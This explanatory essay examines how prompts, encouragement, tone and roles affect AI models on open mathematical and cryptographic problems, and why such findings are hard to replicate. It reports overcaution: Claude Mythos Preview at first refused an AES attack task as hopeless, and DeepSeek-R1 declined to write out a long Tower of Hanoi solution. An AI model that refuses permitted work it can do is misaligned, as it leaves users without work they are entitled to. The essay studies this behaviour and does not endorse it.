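The cycle double cover conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of a graph in two. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. For example, if three lines a, b and c join the same two points, the loops ab, bc and ca use each line twice. Mathematicians had sought a general proof since the 1970s. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found one using up to 64 agents (copies of the model working in parallel).

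OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* assigns no expert role and consists mostly of procedures for running a search. The lead agent had to start with very different approaches, keep most agents from learning which one looked best, and stop assigning agents to an approach that had stalled. Adversarial agents had to check every candidate proof for specific mistakes, such as treating a closed path that repeats a line as a proper loop. OpenAI also told the model to assume that a complete proof exists and to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

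These instructions give a strategy for organising the search, but not for the proof. The successful proof starts from a known theorem about flows, and "flow formulations" is one of about ten kinds of approach the agents were to explore. So the prompt hardly pointed to the approach that worked, although it may have kept the model from settling on another one too early.

It is unclear which instructions mattered. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the model did not need the eight hours the prompt demanded. The demand might still have made it less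 likely to stop early.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof short and elementary. He suspects that people tried the natural first step, saw it fail and moved on, whereas the model kept trying small variations. That persistence could have come from the prompt, the model's training or the use of 64 agents. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to give the same model the conjecture alone, then add, one at a time, the agents, the procedures and the assumption that a proof exists.

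*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a small comparison of this kind on other open problems. An agent that could delegate work to subagents, keep a to-do list and store notes solved no more of the open conjectures than a basic agent with few tools. The comparison did not include OpenAI's detailed procedures, but it is a reason not to assume that an elaborate setup helps.

### A cipher attack by a reluctant model

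The other case involved AES, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attacks. At first the model would not work on the problem, replying that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

A researcher then wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In response, Claude rewrote its harness, the software that gives the agents their instructions and tools, to call for novel ideas. This produced some progress on six rounds, and the researcher suggested trying seven.

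Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive messages. In the first, sent while Claude was still looking for simple attacks, the researcher described a "highly inteligent [sic] model as good top researcher" and asked for new attacks. In the second, the researcher rejected Claude's proposal to switch to another cipher, and in the third, repeated that the aim was not "low hanging fruit". Three days later, Claude found the central idea of an attack that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical.

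This case is more informative about strategy than OpenAI's because we can compare what Claude did before and after the message. Claude went from looking for easy weaknesses to developing a new kind of attack. But the comparison to a top researcher is only loosely a role, and the same message also stated the goal. By then Claude also had a new harness and a new target, and it then wrote several hundred million more tokens. Any of these changes could explain the result.

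In a cleaner test, researchers would save the run just before the message and continue several copies from that point. Some copies would get "Keep going", some would get "Find new attacks", and the rest would get the comparison to a top researcher, with or without the request for new attacks.

Anthropic's announcement also describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Claude found the attack in about 60 hours, and the human input was mostly project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Anthropic mentions no initial refusal in this case. Strong encouragement may therefore be unnecessary on some hard problems, but the two projects also differed in problem, harness and researcher.

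### Encouragement and self-belief

Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and his colleagues spent months working with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a model repeatedly rewrites programs to find better solutions. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he said that phrases such as "You can do this" seemed to help, but "We don't know why." The team matched or improved on the best known result for 59 of 67 problems, but that figure reflects the whole system, not the effect of encouragement.

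Encouragement could work in two ways, because a model has to attempt a problem before it can solve it:

P(solve) = P(try) × P(solve | try)

Suppose a model seriously attempts 5% of problems and solves 10% of those it attempts, or 0.5% overall. If encouragement raises the share it seriously attempts to 90%, it solves 9% overall, 18 times as many, without being any better at mathematics. A study that records only solutions cannot distinguish this increase in serious attempts from a better choice of method.

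This explanation fits AlphaEvolve less well, because its software keeps requesting new programs even if the model is pessimistic. Encouragement might lead the model to propose bolder changes, or the researchers' impression might be wrong.

In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Goedecke (2026), a software engineer, argues that almost everything depends on whether the model tries. He thinks wording matters little when a model can do a task, unless the model underestimates its own ability. One of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, moves, and DeepSeek-R1 declined to write them all out, although a model can easily produce that much text.

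Getting a model to attempt a hard problem does not ensure that it can solve it. Goedecke notes that a small Qwen model will attempt the eight-disk puzzle after someone removes its tendency to refuse, but it fails about halfway through. He expects encouragement to help less as companies train models on examples of AI solving hard problems, and as reports of such discoveries enter the training data.

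His argument fits the AES case and the weak effect of expert roles on accuracy, but it fits the game studies less well. In Ye and colleagues' study, changing only the layout of a persona changed how often models cooperated, even though every model is able to cooperate or defect. When a model is capable of several strategies, its ability doesn't determine which one it uses, and wording can still affect the result.

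An accidental comparison gives Goedecke some support. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a doctoral student and a pair of cryptographers who used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in different ways on the same problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart. However, if one of the efforts had failed, it would probably not have made the news.

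### Old models in new papers

Studies of prompting often describe models well behind the best available. The table shows this for three papers on tone and one on roles. Because rankings vary between tests, the last column names one of the strongest public models at the time rather than the single strongest.

| Study | Models tested, with release dates | Paper | A leading model then |
|---|---|---|---|
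| Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone* | GPT-4o (May 2024) | October 2025 | GPT-5 |
| Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* | GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* | Four models, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 nano (August 2025) | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
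| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | Eight models, from Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

Even the newest model in each study was 8 to 17 months old when the paper appeared. Publication accounts for only part of the delay. Dobariya and Kumar followed up their 2025 paper, *Mind Your Tone*, with a 2026 paper of the same name. They ran the tests for the follow-up in February and published them in May, but GPT-4o was already 21 months old by February.

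The choice of models explains much of the remaining lag. Cheap models allow more repetitions, older ones allow comparison with earlier work, and experiments on activations need models with public weights. Sun and Zhang's 2026 study of altruism, for example, used Qwen2.5-7B, a model from September 2024. Cai and colleagues chose models for their efficiency and wide availability. The delay is avoidable, since the *ANIMASK* study of story characters used six models from 2026.

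Companies also retire models, which can make a result impossible to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in the Fortune article *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* that GPT-4o was no longer available to most users by November 2026. But anyone who has kept a copy of a model with public weights can run it again.

A company can update a model without changing the model's name. Researchers who repeat an experiment and get a different result then can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the model has changed.

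### Rude prompts, tested again

The research on rude prompts shows how quickly a finding can weaken. In the 2025 study, Dobariya and Kumar put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones. A very polite version began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "Hey gofer, figure this out." The 2026 follow-up repeated the test with the same model and questions. Average accuracy over ten runs was as follows:

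| Tone | 2025 paper | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones shrank from 4 points to 0.4. Both papers call the model ChatGPT-4o, a name that covers several dated versions, so a model update may have contributed to the drop.

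The original evidence was also weaker than its small p-values make it look. A difference of four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. Repeating the test ten times shows whether the difference is stable for those 50 questions, but not whether it would appear with others. If the rude prompts got exactly two more questions right and lost none, a test that treats each question as one observation would give p = 0.5.

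Cai and colleagues used some of the same prefixes with 1,446 questions and three other models. The models usually scored slightly lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones, but most differences were not statistically significant. The clearest differences were in philosophy, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about 3 points higher with neutral prompts than with very rude ones. Because the models were different, this was not a strict replication.

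Dobariya and Kumar also tested seven tones, including threats, on 570 questions from the MMLU exam collection. They used the same set and the same four models in both of their 2026 papers, and the effect of a threat changed sign in three of the models. The table gives accuracy with a threat minus accuracy with a neutral prompt, in percentage points:

| Model | May 2026 paper | July 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
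| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The July experiment used different threats, told the models to show their reasoning step by step, and added a prefix to the neutral condition, which had none in the earlier experiment. Because of these differences, the results show that an effect as large as 11 points can depend on details of the experiment that have little to do with tone, but not that the models changed.

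The main finding in July was that tone changed the length of the answers more than their accuracy. Within a single model, average length varied by up to 44.3%. But the prefixes also contained instructions. The rude one included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", while the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question "carefully", so a courteous request for brevity might have shortened the answers just as much.

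Reports of the original finding still circulate, although a follow-up found almost no advantage on the same questions. Six months after that follow-up, the headline of the November 2026 Fortune article still begins "Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy".

### Expensive runs and missing failures

Long agent runs are much harder to study than exam questions. The AES attack cost about $100,000 in model use. If one prompt led to success in 80% of runs and another in 20%, detecting the difference would take about ten runs with each, or $2 million in total. If the rates were 60% and 70%, it would take 356 runs with each, or about $71 million in total.

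But costs vary widely. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and computer science that cost less than $2,000 each. At $2,000 a run, the 20-run comparison would cost $40,000, which many research groups could afford. Checking the answers can cost more than producing them. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack.

Open problems add another difficulty because each is a clean test for only a short time. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training or find it in a search. Researchers can still compare prompts on an older model without internet access, if that model is still available.

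Companies also choose which results to announce. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta that successes are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". Readers therefore can't tell whether a prompt that produced ten proofs was tried on 20 problems, which would be impressive, or on 2,000, in which case another prompt might easily do better.

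Published prompts are also sometimes incomplete. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) warns that results may depend on fine details of the first prompt and the later replies. In a long conversation, a researcher's corrections can matter more than the opening instructions, so the opening prompt alone is not enough to repeat the work.

### Findings that outlast the models

Some findings, however, remain true as models change. The best example is that giving a model an expert role does not reliably make it more accurate, which has held in tests from 2023 to 2026.

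The reasons may have changed, though, because recent models have less room to improve on some tests than 2023 models did. Related findings have also not lasted. For example, GPT-3.5's large gain at joining letters depended on a weakness that reasoning models no longer have.

Researchers can use the spread of an effect across models to forecast its size in the next one. If a study tests k models and their effects have standard deviation s, the effect in a similar new model should fall in this range 95% of the time:

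average effect ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t is about 2.8 for five models and 2.4 for eight. Applied to results from Han and colleagues and from Ji and colleagues, the formula gives:

| Effect, in percentage points | Models | Average | Range for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are cooperative" instead of "You are selfish", on cooperation (Han and colleagues) | 5 | −11 | Any value from −100 to +100 |
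| A role, on expert depth (Ji and colleagues) | 8 | +12 | −9 to +33 |
| A role, on meeting all constraints (Ji and colleagues) | 8 | −25 | −37 to −14 |

The cooperation result can't be used to predict even whether the line will help or backfire on the next model. The loss in meeting constraints does give a prediction, which anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra could check. These ranges are probably too narrow, because four of Ji and colleagues' eight models belong to one family and newer models may differ from all eight. A study of older models can still be informative about newer ones if it covers enough different models and their results agree.

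### What would shorten the delay

The simplest remedy is for researchers to test fixed snapshots, which are dated versions of a model that the company does not alter, and to report exactly which one they used. This would have ruled out one explanation for the change in GPT-4o's results. Companies would also need to keep old snapshots available to researchers after withdrawing them from the public. Snapshots would let researchers check old results, but wouldn't show whether those results apply to newer models.

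Automatically rerunning the tests on each new release would address that, and short tests would take little compute. The July study of tone collected 39,900 answers per model by asking 570 questions in seven tones, ten times each. GPT-4o's answers totaled about 11 million output tokens, roughly 1% of what Claude wrote while working on the AES attack.

Reruns still need some human attention. GPT-5 nano does not let users adjust the randomness of its answers, so Kumar and Dobariya could not match its setting to that of the other models. Tests can also become too easy. GPT-5 nano scored above 99% on the original 50 questions in every tone, so the test could no longer detect whether any tone helped. An automatic system would have to replace easy questions while keeping enough old ones to compare models over time.

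For long tasks, publishing every attempt would help more. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They published the harness and all the results. A program checks each proof, so nobody has to spend a month verifying it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none.

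Running two prompts on all 68 problems would cost at most $40,800 per model. But success rates are so low that even a doubling in solutions, from two to four, could be due to chance. Comparing prompts requires problems that models solve about half the time.

First Proof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published, comes closer to that level. OpenAI (2026) released its attempts at all ten problems from the first round, including one it first believed correct and later judged wrong. It also added examples of its prompts, but these were meant to simulate the researchers' interactions with the models and were not a full transcript.

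Records of failed runs would also show directly which strategies a model tried. In the cycle double cover prompt, OpenAI told the lead agent to keep a registry of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea rather than "superficial wording". Comparing registries from several runs with an expert role and several without one would show whether the role changed which approaches the agents tried, even if no run produced a proof.

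The most ambitious remedy is to explain the effects of prompts by how models are trained, so that researchers can predict those effects in models they have not tested. After-the-fact explanations are a poor substitute. Dobariya and Kumar suggested that GPT-5 nano did badly under threats because it treated hostility as a possible attempt to get around its safety rules. Two months later, with new wording, the same model did slightly better with a threat than without one. The change in wording may explain the difference, but the original explanation did not predict it.

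Experiments that change one stage of training at a time, such as Oh and colleagues' training with varied roles, provide firmer evidence. These results are hard to apply to commercial models because companies disclose little about how they train them. Disclosure alone might not be enough, since Zhou and colleagues found that patterns in one open model poorly predicted those in another.

If Goedecke is right that models give up because their training data contain few examples of AI solving open problems, encouragement should help less in models trained after the discoveries of 2026. Researchers could test this by giving older and newer models the same unsolved problems, with and without encouragement, and recording how often each model gives up.
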